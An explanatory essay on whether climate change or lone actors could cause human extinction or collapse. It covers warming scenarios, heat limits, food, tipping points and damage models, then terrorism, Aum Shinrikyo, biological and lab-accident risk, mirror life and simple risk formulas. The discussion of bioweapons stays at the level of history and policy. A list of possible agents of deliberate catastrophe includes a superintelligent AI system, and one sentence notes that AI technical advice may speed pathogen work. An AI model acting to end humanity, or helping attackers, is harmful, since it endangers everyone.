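The world has already warmed by about 1.4 °C. Both UNEP and Climate Action Tracker made their outlook slightly worse in 2026, but mostly because of accounting changes. Climate Action Tracker raised its estimate of warming under current policies from 2.6 °C, mainly because of better data on past emissions. Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the UNEP report, attributed its change to similar revisions and to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

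Many of the most alarming studies of climate change used a much higher pathway called RCP8.5. The number is the extra heat trapped at the end of the century, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. In this pathway, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that its designers chose it in 2011 from about the 90th percentile of available scenarios without new climate policy. Other scientists then mistook it for the most likely future and labelled it "business as usual". Hausfather calculates that it leads to 4.9 °C of warming by 2100.

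The scientists who design these pathways no longer include emissions that high. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) calls them implausible because renewable energy has become cheap, governments have adopted climate policies, and recent emissions have grown more slowly. In the new "high" pathway, people emit 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100, compared with about 126 billion in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5.

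The current course leads to less warming than RCP8.5, but only partly because of progress. Hausfather and his co-authors estimate that policy and technology account for about 0.7 °C of the difference, while the other 1 °C of warming was never likely. Progress has also slowed, and Climate Action Tracker describes governments' collective action as stalled for five years.

The new pathways are only limited reassurance about catastrophe, for three reasons. First, Van Vuuren and colleagues attach no probabilities to them and admit that plausibility is a subjective judgement. Second, they assume that climate change does no damage to the economies producing the emissions. Such damage might cut emissions by shrinking industry, or raise them by undermining the cooperation that climate policy needs. Third, warming continues after 2100. Hausfather finds a one-in-four chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 on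 the medium pathway, and on the high pathway temperatures in 2150 roughly match those that RCP8.5 would have brought by 2100. The delay gives people another fifty years to adapt or cut emissions, but a risk assessment that stops at 2100 leaves out some of the worst outcomes.

### How much warming would that cause?

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Carbon dioxide alone would produce a little over 1 °C. The rest comes from feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker land and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds cause most of the uncertainty because they both reflect sunlight and trap heat, and scientists find it hard to calculate how warming will change the balance.

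The IPCC's fifth assessment, in 2013, gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, the same range that American scientists had proposed in 1979. Its sixth assessment, in 2021, narrowed this to 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%, which leaves up to about a one-in-three chance that the true value is outside the range. Its "very likely" range, with a probability of at least 90%, is 2 to 5 °C.

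The IPCC drew heavily on *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020), which combined studies of the individual feedbacks, the warming measured since the nineteenth century, and traces of ancient climates such as the last ice age. Each kind of evidence has weaknesses. For instance, air pollution has hidden some of the recent warming by reflecting sunlight, and nobody knows exactly how much. But the true sensitivity could be as low as 1.5 °C only if all three kinds of evidence led to overestimates.

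Because each doubling has about the same effect, the eventual warming is roughly

sensitivity × log₂(new concentration ÷ old concentration).

The atmosphere now contains about 430 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, up from 280 ppm before industrialisation. If the level reached 600 ppm and stayed there, the total rise would be slightly more than one doubling (log₂(600/280) ≈ 1.10).

| Climate sensitivity | Eventual warming at 600 ppm |
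|---|---|
| 2.5 °C | 2.7 °C |
| 4 °C | 4.4 °C |
| 5 °C | 5.5 °C |

Depending on climate sensitivity, the same concentration of carbon dioxide could cause either a level of warming that most governments have begun to plan for or one that hardly anyone has studied. If the sensitivity were 2.5 °C for each doubling of carbon dioxide, the concentration would have to reach nearly 1,300 ppm to cause 5.5 °C of warming.

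The world would take centuries to reach these temperatures because the oceans warm slowly, so only part of the warming would arrive by 2100. The example also leaves out other greenhouse gases and assumes people keep emitting enough carbon dioxide to hold its concentration at 600 ppm. If they stopped, the oceans and plants would absorb some of the carbon dioxide, and temperatures would stay roughly level.

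In *Global Warming Has Accelerated*, Hansen and colleagues (2025) put climate sensitivity at about 4.5 °C, above the IPCC's best estimate, partly because they think pollution has hidden more warming than the IPCC assumes. Many other climate scientists disagree. With a sensitivity of 4.5 °C, the eventual warming in the example would be 4.9 °C, which is within the range that a cautious planner would already consider.

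Hausfather and colleagues ran a simple climate model 841 times on a preliminary version of the medium pathway, varying the assumptions about climate sensitivity and how much carbon dioxide stays in the air. About 2% of the runs reached 4 °C by 2100. The World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates the modelling, notes in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still pass 4 °C this century under the high pathway. Warming of 6 °C by 2100 would require, for example, higher emissions than the scenario designers consider plausible or a strong feedback missing from the models.

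### Could the Earth turn into Venus?

In a runaway greenhouse, heating evaporates water, the vapour traps more heat, and the process continues until the oceans boil away. This would certainly kill everyone. Ordinary warming stops because a hotter planet sends more heat into space. But once the air contains enough water vapour, the outgoing heat reaches a ceiling. *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates* (Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) puts this ceiling at about 282 watts per square metre. A planet that absorbs more sunlight than that cannot get rid of the excess.

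The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre. Carbon dioxide makes it harder for heat to escape but does not make the Sun brighter, so extra gas alone would not push the planet over the limit for a runaway greenhouse. Goldblatt and Watson (2012) concluded in *The runaway greenhouse* that people almost certainly could not start the process by adding carbon dioxide, though they admitted that scientists understand very hot, wet atmospheres poorly. Evidence from the distant past supports their conclusion. About 50 million years ago, the air held well over 1,000 ppm of carbon dioxide and the planet was more than 10 °C warmer than in the nineteenth century, yet the oceans did not boil away and mammals flourished.

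A weaker version of the danger is the loss of low sheets of cloud over the subtropical oceans, which reflect a lot of sunlight. *Possible climate transitions from breakup of stratocumulus decks under greenhouse warming* (Schneider, Kaul and Pressel, 2019) simulated a small patch of such cloud in great detail. The clouds broke up at about 1,200 ppm of CO2, and the paper estimated that losing them would add about 8 °C to global warming. Combined with the warming that had already occurred by then, this would probably make large parts of the tropics unlivable.

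That threshold is uncertain because it comes from a simplified simulation of one type of cloud, but it is a long way off. On the new high pathway, people emit about 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100. It takes about 7.8 billion tonnes to raise the concentration by 1 ppm. Even if every tonne stayed in the air, the concentration would reach only about 910 ppm, and the land and oceans absorb roughly half of what people emit. People could still reach 1,200 ppm by burning fossil fuels heavily for another century or two.

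### Heat that the body cannot survive

People cool themselves by sweating, but sweat cools the skin only if it evaporates. The wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading on a thermometer wrapped in damp cloth, measures the combined effect of heat and humidity. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, even a healthy person who is naked, in the shade and in front of a fan cannot lose heat and will die within hours.

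Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, found that at about 7 °C of global warming, some regions would begin to pass the survivable wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C for long enough to kill people. At 11 or 12 °C of warming, these regions would include the places where most people now live. A few places near the Persian Gulf and in the Indus valley have already reached a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, but only for an hour or two.

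Laboratory work since then has found a lower limit. When volunteers did light activity in a heated chamber, their core temperatures began to climb at wet-bulb temperatures of about 31 °C in humid air, and at lower ones in dry air. In *Greatly enhanced risk to humans as a consequence of empirically determined lower moist heat stress tolerance*, Vecellio, Kong and colleagues (2023) applied these results to climate projections. With 2 °C of global warming, billions of people in South Asia, eastern China and sub-Saharan Africa would face some hours of such heat each year. At 3 or 4 °C, the heat would last much longer and spread to other regions.

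That is enough to kill very large numbers of people, especially where people work outdoors and electricity is unreliable. Climate Action Tracker lists more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026 among the effects of only about 1.4 °C of warming. Extinction would require lethal heat almost everywhere, including Canada, Patagonia and the Tibetan plateau, and no projection for this century shows anything close to that. The more realistic fear is that hundreds of millions of people might have to leave their homes, or depend on air conditioning that fails in a blackout.

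### Failure of the food supply

*Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, by Hultgren, Carleton and colleagues (2025), is one of the largest studies of crops and climate. They used yields of six staple crops from more than 12,000 regions to estimate the effects of weather, including how farmers had adjusted to hotter conditions. Each additional degree of global warming would cut food production by about 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4% of present consumption. If emissions stay high, yields at the end of the century would be about 24% lower than without further warming. Adaptation and rising incomes would offset only about a third of the losses.

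On the medium pathway, the world would warm by another 1.5 °C by 2100. At the rate Hultgren and colleagues found, that would mean a loss of about 180 kilocalories per person per day, or 6.6%. Better seeds, fertiliser and irrigation might more than make up for this, as they have for past losses. In an emergency, people could also eat much of the grain now fed to animals. Cassidy, West and colleagues calculated in *Redefining agricultural yields* (2013) that 36% of crop calories go to animals, which return only a small part of them as meat, milk and eggs.

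Average crop loss is an unreliable guide to famine, because people can starve while the world has enough food. Drought might ruin harvests in North America, Europe and China in the same summer. Exporting countries might then ban sales abroad to protect their own citizens, as several did when prices rose in 2007 and 2008, and countries that depend on imports would suffer most. World cereal stocks cover only about a third of a year's use, and much of that belongs to governments that would not share it. Such a crisis could kill millions of people. To end civilisation, it would have to outlast the reserves, continue despite attempts to plant other crops, and bring down states that still grew enough to feed themselves.

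### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, even if warming stops. Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*. Their best estimates of these thresholds have wide ranges, and the changes happen at very different speeds.

| What would tip | Warming at which it tips (range) | Time it would take (range) | Main effect |
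|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8–3) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) | About 7 metres of sea-level rise |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1–3) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) | About 3 metres of sea-level rise |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C (2–6) | 100 years (50–200) | Loss of forest and its carbon |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4 °C (1.4–8) | 50 years (15–300) | Cooling in Europe, shifts in tropical rain |

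Melting ice sheets would eventually flood many of the world's great cities, but over centuries, which gives people time to move. The Amazon's collapse would release enough carbon to warm the planet by another 0.1 or 0.2 °C. The IPCC considers it very unlikely that methane from frozen deposits under the sea will noticeably speed up warming this century, though some writers have feared a sudden burst. No known chain of tipping points would add the further 5 or 10 °C that would threaten people directly, although the cloud simulation shows that researchers may not have found all the thresholds.

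The Atlantic overturning circulation is the most worrying of the four for civilisation, because it could change within a lifetime. Warm, salty water flows north near the surface of the Atlantic, cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and returns south at depth. Rain and melting ice make the northern surface water fresher and therefore lighter, so less of it sinks. The weaker flow brings less salt north, which weakens the circulation further.

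Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about how far the Atlantic overturning circulation could weaken. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker, Bell and colleagues tested 34 climate models with four times the pre-industrial carbon dioxide, and also with huge additions of fresh water. The circulation weakened in all of them but never stopped completely, because winds around Antarctica kept drawing deep water to the surface. In *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections*, Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues looked at simulations that continued for centuries. The northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of the runs with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions.

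The disagreement is partly about what counts as a collapse. In the study by Baker and colleagues, the circulation that survived was often weak, and Drijfhout and colleagues also found that a shallow circulation remained. The percentages are shares of a small number of computer runs, so they don't give the odds for the real ocean, but a quarter of the low-emission runs is still too many to dismiss. The high-emission runs used the pathway that Van Vuuren and colleagues have now retired.

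A collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) would have severe effects. Van Westen and Baatsen (2025), in *European Temperature Extremes Under Different AMOC Scenarios in the Community Earth System Model*, simulated a collapse in a world 2 °C warmer. A one-in-ten-year cold spell brought London close to −20 °C. Lenton and colleagues warned in the *Global Tipping Points Report* (2023) that a collapse combined with global warming could remove about half the world's area suitable for growing wheat and maize. Such a collapse is the clearest route to a global catastrophe that climate scientists have studied. But extinction would still be very unlikely, because people could farm large areas, including much of the southern hemisphere, and the planet as a whole would cool slightly.

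### Halstead and Kemp

In his report *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), the researcher John Halstead reviewed these routes and judged the direct risk of extinction to be very small. Emissions will probably be much lower than in RCP8.5, so extreme warming is improbable. Earth's history suggests that the planet would remain habitable even if it happened, since mammals lived through much hotter periods. Agricultural models project that warming will make harvests smaller than they would otherwise have been, but usually still larger than today's, because technology keeps improving. Halstead expects most people in 2100 to be richer than people are now, despite serious suffering in the poorest and hottest countries. He worries more that climate change could contribute to war.

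Kemp and colleagues argue in *Climate Endgame* that scientists have studied the worst cases of warming too little to dismiss them, though they do not claim that extinction is likely. They propose research on four subjects: whether warming could cause mass extinctions of other species, how it could kill very large numbers of people, how disasters could cascade through fragile societies, and how to assess these risks together with other global dangers. They focus particularly on famine, extreme weather, war and infectious disease, which could worsen one another.

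"Climate Endgame" projects that the number of people living in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C could rise from about 30 million now, mostly in the Sahara and along the Gulf coast, to 2 billion by 2070. The projection uses SSP3-7.0, a pathway with high emissions and rapid population growth, which produces 3.7 °C of warming by 2100 in Hausfather's calculations. The highest of the new pathways produces 3.3 °C, so the exposed population would probably be smaller, or reach that size later, though even a quarter of it would be 500 million people.

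Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) made a broader version of this complaint in a letter, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, arguing that climate research already gave too much space to implausibly high emissions. Kemp and colleagues replied that moderate emissions could also cause extreme warming if the climate proved very sensitive. Both points are sound. Scientists had written thousands of papers using the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5, but mostly about its physical effects or damage to one crop or region at a time. They had written little about how a whole society might fail at 4 °C of warming, whatever level of emissions caused it.

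Evidence from the ancient past is also mixed. Halstead is reassured by past warm periods that had no mass extinctions. But Song, Kemp (a different researcher) and colleagues (2021), in *Thresholds of temperature change for mass extinctions*, found that large extinctions of marine animals over the past 450 million years tended to accompany temperature changes of more than 5.2 °C that were fast by geological standards. Today's warming is far faster than most of those changes. Humans, however, can adapt in ways that marine animals can't, such as storing grain, building greenhouses and moving to other continents by ship. The record therefore gives good reason to fear for other species but less reason to fear for humans, though people depend on some of those species for food.

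Luke Kemp denies that any single hazard is an existential risk and rejects the question of whether climate change is one. The harm a hazard does depends on who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and how they respond, so he would instead ask how much climate change adds to the total danger. Similarly, doctors treat high blood pressure because it raises the risk of death, although the recorded cause is usually a stroke.

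This is a good objection to anyone who shows that warming cannot kill everyone by itself and then stops worrying about it, but it does not settle how much warming adds to other dangers. A factor that worsens every other danger by a tenth matters less than one that doubles them, so someone deciding where to spend money still has to estimate the size of the effect. Kemp is right that "no" is an incomplete answer, but Halstead's "no" fits the physical evidence well on the narrow question of whether warming could directly cause extinction.

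Collapse is harder to judge than extinction. *Climate change and the threat to civilization* (Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo, 2022) separates three possibilities. Warming might cause a few vulnerable states to collapse while the rest of the world copes. It might ruin cities and national governments across most of the world, leaving a few that survive in hardship. Or it might destroy large cities and states everywhere. The first is easy to imagine at 3 °C, since drought and hunger already add to the troubles of fragile states. The third would also require the collapse of rich, cold countries such as Norway or Canada, which can buy food and whose own farmland might become more productive.

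### Why economic models cannot settle the question

Economists' estimates of the damage from warming, measured as a share of world output, often look small. The best-known model is the economist William Nordhaus's DICE. In its 2016 version, 3 °C of warming reduces world output by about 2%, and 6 °C reduces it by about 8%. If these figures were reliable, there would be no reason to fear a collapse.

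Nordhaus fitted a simple curve to studies of modest warming, in which the damage grows with the square of the temperature. Nothing in the data shows that the same curve holds at 6 °C. Martin Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, added one term to a similar curve. If T is the warming in degrees, the share of output lost on the simple curve is

1 − 1 ÷ (1 + (T/20.46)²),

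and on Weitzman's it is

1 − 1 ÷ (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754).

| Warming | Loss on the simple curve | Loss on Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 6 °C | 8% | 50% |
| 12 °C | 26% | 99% |

At 2 °C the two curves are so close that economists cannot tell which is correct from data on the temperatures people have experienced. But at 6 °C one curve implies a bad recession and the other implies the loss of half the world's economy.

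The models also rest on the assumption that civilisation survives. If the world economy grows by 2% a year for 75 years, it reaches 4.4 times its present size. Subtracting 8% still leaves it about four times as large as today. A modeller who starts with steady growth and subtracts a percentage will never find a collapse, because the equations leave out bankrupt governments, closed borders and food riots. Prices also understate how much people depend on some goods. Farming accounts for about 4% of world output, so in a careless calculation the loss of every harvest on Earth would be a 4% loss, although nearly everyone would starve.

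Newer studies use the recorded effects of weather on economic growth and often find much larger damage, but their results can be fragile. *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024) estimated that world income would be 19% lower by the middle of the century than without climate change. Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025) found that faulty data from Uzbekistan alone had a huge influence on the results. Without Uzbekistan, the estimated loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. *Nature* retracted the original paper in December 2025. A loss of 23% would still be far more than DICE suggests, but neither estimate describes a ruined world economy.

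A model that leaves out collapse gives no information about its probability. Weitzman chose the extra term, which halves the economy at 6 °C, to represent his own judgement of how bad such warming might be, and used it to argue for cutting emissions as insurance. It is a mistake to lower an estimate of the probability of collapse because DICE shows small losses, or to raise it because DICE could not have shown large ones.

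A case for a high probability of collapse would need evidence about how it would happen. Researchers could study how often several major harvests would fail together at 3 or 4 °C of warming, how long trade and food reserves would last, and whether the failure of some states would bring down others that still had food and power. Kemp and colleagues asked for such research. Existing studies of heat, crops and ocean currents show how warming could kill millions of people, and perhaps many more, but they do not show how the strongest states would fall or why their survivors could never rebuild.

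## How much harm could one person do?

The deadliest attack by people without a state behind them killed about 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001. Nineteen hijackers carried it out after long preparation by al-Qaeda, an organisation with money and training camps abroad. Nobody acting alone has killed nearly as many people. To kill everyone now alive, an attacker would have to kill more than two and a half million times as many people as the hijackers did.

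The table lists some of the worst cases and two well-known attacks that used chemical or biological weapons. The tolls for Uganda and Oklahoma City come from *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016), a study of the people who might misuse dangerous technologies.

| Event | Who did it | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September attacks, 2001 | 19 hijackers from al-Qaeda | 2,977 |
| Murders by a doomsday cult, Uganda, 2000 | The cult's leaders | 778 |
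| Bombing of Air India Flight 182, 1985 | A small militant group | 329 |
| Subway fire in Daegu, South Korea, 2003 | One man | 192 |
| Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | One man, with some help | 168 |
| Crash of Germanwings Flight 9525, 2015 | The co-pilot | 149 |
| Bombing and shootings in Norway, 2011 | One man | 77 |
| Nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway, 1995 | The religious movement Aum Shinrikyo | 13 |
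| Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 | One government scientist, according to the FBI | 5 |

Fire, explosives and aircraft have killed far more people than the most feared weapons, mainly because they are familiar and usually work.

Aum Shinrikyo had much greater resources than most terrorists. It had about 10,000 members in Japan, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and recruits with science degrees. According to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), its leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that Aum had to start the coming apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After the movement failed to win seats in Japan's parliament, it sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands.

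Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) interviewed former members for their study *Aum Shinrikyo*. Aum tried several times to attack people with biological weapons, but no deaths from these attempts are known. Asahara had put a loyal follower in charge of the biological work whose training did not match the task. Few of the staff had practical experience, and secrecy kept them from asking outsiders for help. Aum did better with chemistry, where it had a more capable scientist, but its factory for making nerve agent by the tonne suffered accidents and never worked as planned. Members made the sarin used in the subway attack in a hurry because they expected a police raid.

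Aum's failure is good evidence that money and degrees are not enough, but weaker evidence that a later group would fail, because it is a single case and the tools of biology have improved in the thirty years since. Japanese police also took nine months to act against Aum after it killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994. A more competent group might have used that time to correct its mistakes.

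### Why biology is the main worry

A contagious disease can kill people far from where an attacker released it, because each victim may infect others, whereas a bomb does its damage where it explodes. Kallenborn and Ackerman, who study terrorism, think biological weapons are the only existing weapons that terrorists could plausibly make and use by themselves to threaten all of humanity. Even a group that somehow obtained nuclear weapons would not have enough of them to do so.

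Suppose each infected person infects two others. Starting from one person, the total number of infections would pass the present world population after 32 rounds. Real epidemics slow down long before that, as sick people meet fewer and fewer people who can still catch the disease. In the simplest mathematical model, if each case at the start causes R others, the share of the population that eventually becomes infected, z, satisfies

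z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

A disease can spread around the world without infecting everyone. If each early case infects two other people on average (R = 2), about 80% of people eventually catch the disease (z ≈ 0.80), and about 1.7 billion escape it even if nobody takes precautions. A more contagious disease would infect more people, but people would close borders, stay at home and look for a vaccine, and some live in places that few travellers reach.

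Biological skills are also becoming more common. Kallenborn and Ackerman use the term "deskilling" to describe how, as techniques improve, people need less education and experience to alter a microorganism. Every year hundreds of teams of school pupils and undergraduates enter an international genetic engineering competition, and the winners do work that only experts in advanced laboratories could have done several years earlier. The cost of reading DNA has also fallen. The first draft of the human genome took a $3 billion international project, but reading one person's genome now costs less than $1,000, according to the astronomer Martin Rees in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article he wrote with the psychologist Steven Pinker. However, reading DNA is much easier than designing an organism that behaves as intended, so an attacker's work has become easier by less than the fall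 in price suggests.

Governments cannot simply lock these techniques away, because, as Huemer pointed out, doctors need them too.

Experts disagree about how close the danger is. Some of the researchers whom Kallenborn and Ackerman cite consider it overblown because living things are hard to engineer, since a gene may have several effects and a trait may depend on many genes. Others think engineered threats are close to certain as the techniques spread. In 2018, a committee of the American National Academies took a middle position, describing several bottlenecks in making a pathogen but accepting that scientists could overcome most or all of them in time. AI systems that give technical advice may shorten that time.

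### Accidents

A person could also start a pandemic by mistake. Torres calls deliberate catastrophes "terror" and accidental ones "error", and expects that many more people could cause a catastrophe by error.

Laboratories have already had serious accidents. In 1977 a strain of influenza that had vanished in the 1950s reappeared and spread around the world. It had hardly changed, so it probably came from a laboratory's stored samples or a vaccine trial. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos cites it as a precedent for a man-made pandemic. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, leaked from the Pirbright laboratory in southern England and caused an outbreak. Torres says an American government laboratory once contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a deadly bird flu. Since professionals make such mistakes in closely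 regulated laboratories, Torres expects hobbyists working at home to make more.

Some scientists deliberately make viruses more dangerous to study them. In 2011 a Dutch group and an American one did this with bird flu, hoping that vaccine makers could prepare before a similar virus evolved naturally. Critics thought the benefit was too small to justify the risk of escape or theft. The American government stopped funding such experiments in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017, and announced a new pause in 2025.

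A laboratory accident could kill millions of people, but it is unlikely to kill everyone. People who cause an accident usually want to stop the outbreak and can help others do so, though they may hide it out of fear or shame. Most laboratories also work with diseases that humanity has already survived.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the opposite.

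In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and that it might have few natural enemies. They thought creating one would take at least ten years and a lot of money. They asked scientists not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed it would be safe. Adamala had earlier worked towards making mirror cells.

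Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the danger, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Deciding which earlier steps to forbid is harder. Mirror molecules cannot reproduce by themselves, and chemists hope to make long-lasting drugs from them. Banning only the creation of mirror bacteria would sacrifice very little, but banning everything that might lead to them could deprive patients of useful medicines.

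The warning could be mistaken, because the organism does not exist and biologists have to reason from ordinary bacteria and from mirror molecules studied separately. But the precaution has few drawbacks and the possible harm is enormous, so taking it does not require much certainty that the warning is right.

For now, no single person could cause this catastrophe, because only large, well-funded teams could attempt the work. That also makes it unusually easy to prevent. In Bostrom's urn metaphor, scientists have noticed a possible black ball before drawing it, while only a few people can reach it. But publishing the warning also alerted malicious people to the danger, as it would have if Szilard had published one in the "easy nukes" story.

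### Who would want everyone dead?

Even a weapon that could kill everyone needs somebody willing to use it. Torres uses the term "agential risk" for the part of the danger that depends on who might use a technology, and complains that researchers have paid much more attention to the technologies themselves. In a thought experiment, Torres compares two planets. The first has many weapons that could end the species, but its inhabitants are gentle and almost never fight. The second has only one such weapon, but its inhabitants are always at war. Someone who counted only the weapons would wrongly conclude that the first planet was more dangerous.

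Torres then asks who would press a button that killed every human being. Such a person would have to accept their own death and also want everyone else to die. That rules out most states and political movements. Al-Qaeda and the government of North Korea, for example, both want to change the world and still be part of it. Torres lists five kinds of agent that might nevertheless cause an existential catastrophe on purpose:

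- a superintelligent AI system
- individuals or groups with unusual private motives, such as revenge
- radical environmentalists who think the Earth would be better off without humans
- religious extremists who want to bring on the end of the world
- rogue states, which would be more likely to impose a permanent tyranny than to kill everyone

Torres found no notable religious group that wanted to kill both itself and the rest of humanity. In 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves but nobody else. Aum's followers hoped to survive the world war they wanted to start.

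Torres thinks people with private grievances are probably the most numerous of these groups. They include the two teenagers who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, and Torres finds it plausible that they would have pressed the button. But unlike pressing a button, mastering a difficult technology takes years, and a person in a suicidal rage would have to keep the same purpose all that time without getting better, giving up or attracting attention. Gizmodo's *Yes, One Person Could Actually Destroy the World* calls someone with both the wish and the means a SIMAD, short for "single individual, massively destructive".

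Kallenborn and Ackerman define existential terrorism as action by a non-state individual or group that might cause human extinction or a worldwide collapse of civilisation. Like Huemer, they think it almost certain that a few people somewhere want to exterminate humanity. But such an attack would be much easier for a group than for one person, and everyone in the group would usually have to share the aim. The group would need an ideology, and few ideologies call for everyone's death.

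Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three beliefs that might lead someone to seek human extinction. Some believers think that the present world must perish so that a better one can replace it. Some extreme environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet. A version of negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about reducing suffering, could imply that painlessly ending all life would be a kindness, although Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it.

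Each new recruit could also betray the plot. In 1972, RISE, a radical environmental group in Chicago, wanted to kill most of humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few chosen survivors. Police arrested its two leaders after members informed on them.

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways in which terrorists could contribute to an existential catastrophe. First, they could attack humanity with their own weapon or trick nuclear powers into a war. Second, they could sabotage an attempt to prevent another disaster, for example by disabling a spacecraft sent to deflect an asteroid. Third, they could do more damage than they intended. If a terrorist group killed thousands of people with an engineered disease, frightened governments might restrict biological research so severely that scientists could not respond to a worse natural epidemic later.

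The easier of these acts depend heavily on luck. A few armed people could disrupt a climate summit, but governments could hold another a few weeks later. Sabotaging the asteroid mission would be disastrous only if a large asteroid was about to hit Earth. A direct attack would depend less on luck but would require skills and resources far beyond those of an ordinary terrorist group. Kallenborn and Ackerman therefore consider existential terrorism possible but extremely unlikely in the near to medium term. They reach this judgement by reasoning about each route, without calculating a probability.

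### Counting the people who could do it

A simple formula shows why some people still worry. Suppose that N people are capable of attempting an attack of some chosen size. Each has a probability p of trying in a given year, and each attempt has a probability s of succeeding. If they act independently, the chance of at least one success in a year is

1 − (1 − ps)^N.

In an invented example, 30,000 people are capable of attempting mass harm, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying each year. On average, there is one attempt about every 33 years. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the risk is 0.3% a year and about 26% over a century. With ten times as many capable people, the risk over a century is about 95%, even though each person is no more likely to try or to succeed.

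The result depends heavily on the invented inputs. In the table, p is always one in a million, and s starts at one in ten unless stated otherwise.

| Assumption | Risk over a century |
|---|---|
| 30,000 capable people | 26% |
| 300,000 capable people | 95% |
| 30,000 capable people, and 270,000 novices who succeed once in a thousand attempts | 28% |
| 30,000 capable people, whose chance of success falls by 2% a year | 12% |
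| 30,000 capable people at first, growing by 2% a year | 61% |

The row with the novices is the most realistic correction to the simple model. When a technology spreads, most of the newcomers are less skilled than the pioneers. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and from colleagues and cannot get it from written instructions. Aum's scientists had books and money but not enough of this experience. An attacker must also complete every task in a series. Someone with a 50% chance at each of five tasks will complete all five about 3% of the time. Better tools that raise each chance to 90% would raise the overall chance to 59%, so a technology that helps a little at every stage can be much more dangerous than one that solves a single problem completely.

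The chance that someone attempts an attack, p, also varies with skill. Most people who spend ten years training as virologists want to prevent disease, and employers can check their staff. Both lower p among the most capable people. But a few people might learn the skills because they want to attack, and for them p would be close to one. People also don't act independently, since one attack may inspire imitators and lead governments to tighten controls.

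Defences may improve or worsen relative to attacks. For example, scientists produced vaccines against Covid-19 within a year. In the table, the difference between 12% and 61% comes entirely from whether defenders improve faster than the number of attackers grows.

An estimate of existential risk depends most on what counts as a successful attack. If success means killing a million people, a 26% risk over a century would be alarming, but if one such attack in a hundred went on to kill everybody, the risk of extinction would be only about 0.3%.

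### How long would civilisation last?

Sotos used almost the same model to ask why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. His answer is that technical civilisations may discover biotechnology and then soon destroy themselves. He combines the chances of trying and succeeding into one number, P, which also covers accidents. If E is the number of people or organisations able to end civilisation, the chance that it survives for y years is

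(1 − P)^(Ey).

This probability reaches one half after about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years, by which time civilisation is as likely as not to have ended.

To estimate how many people might gain this ability, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million author names, about 180,000 of them on at least five papers. If a future discovery gave 10,000 people the power to end civilisation, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of using it in any year, civilisation would have an even chance of surviving for about 700 years. If the number of such people grew by 2% a year, that period would fall to about 135 years. If all 180,000 of the more experienced authors had the power and their number stayed constant, it would be about 39 years.

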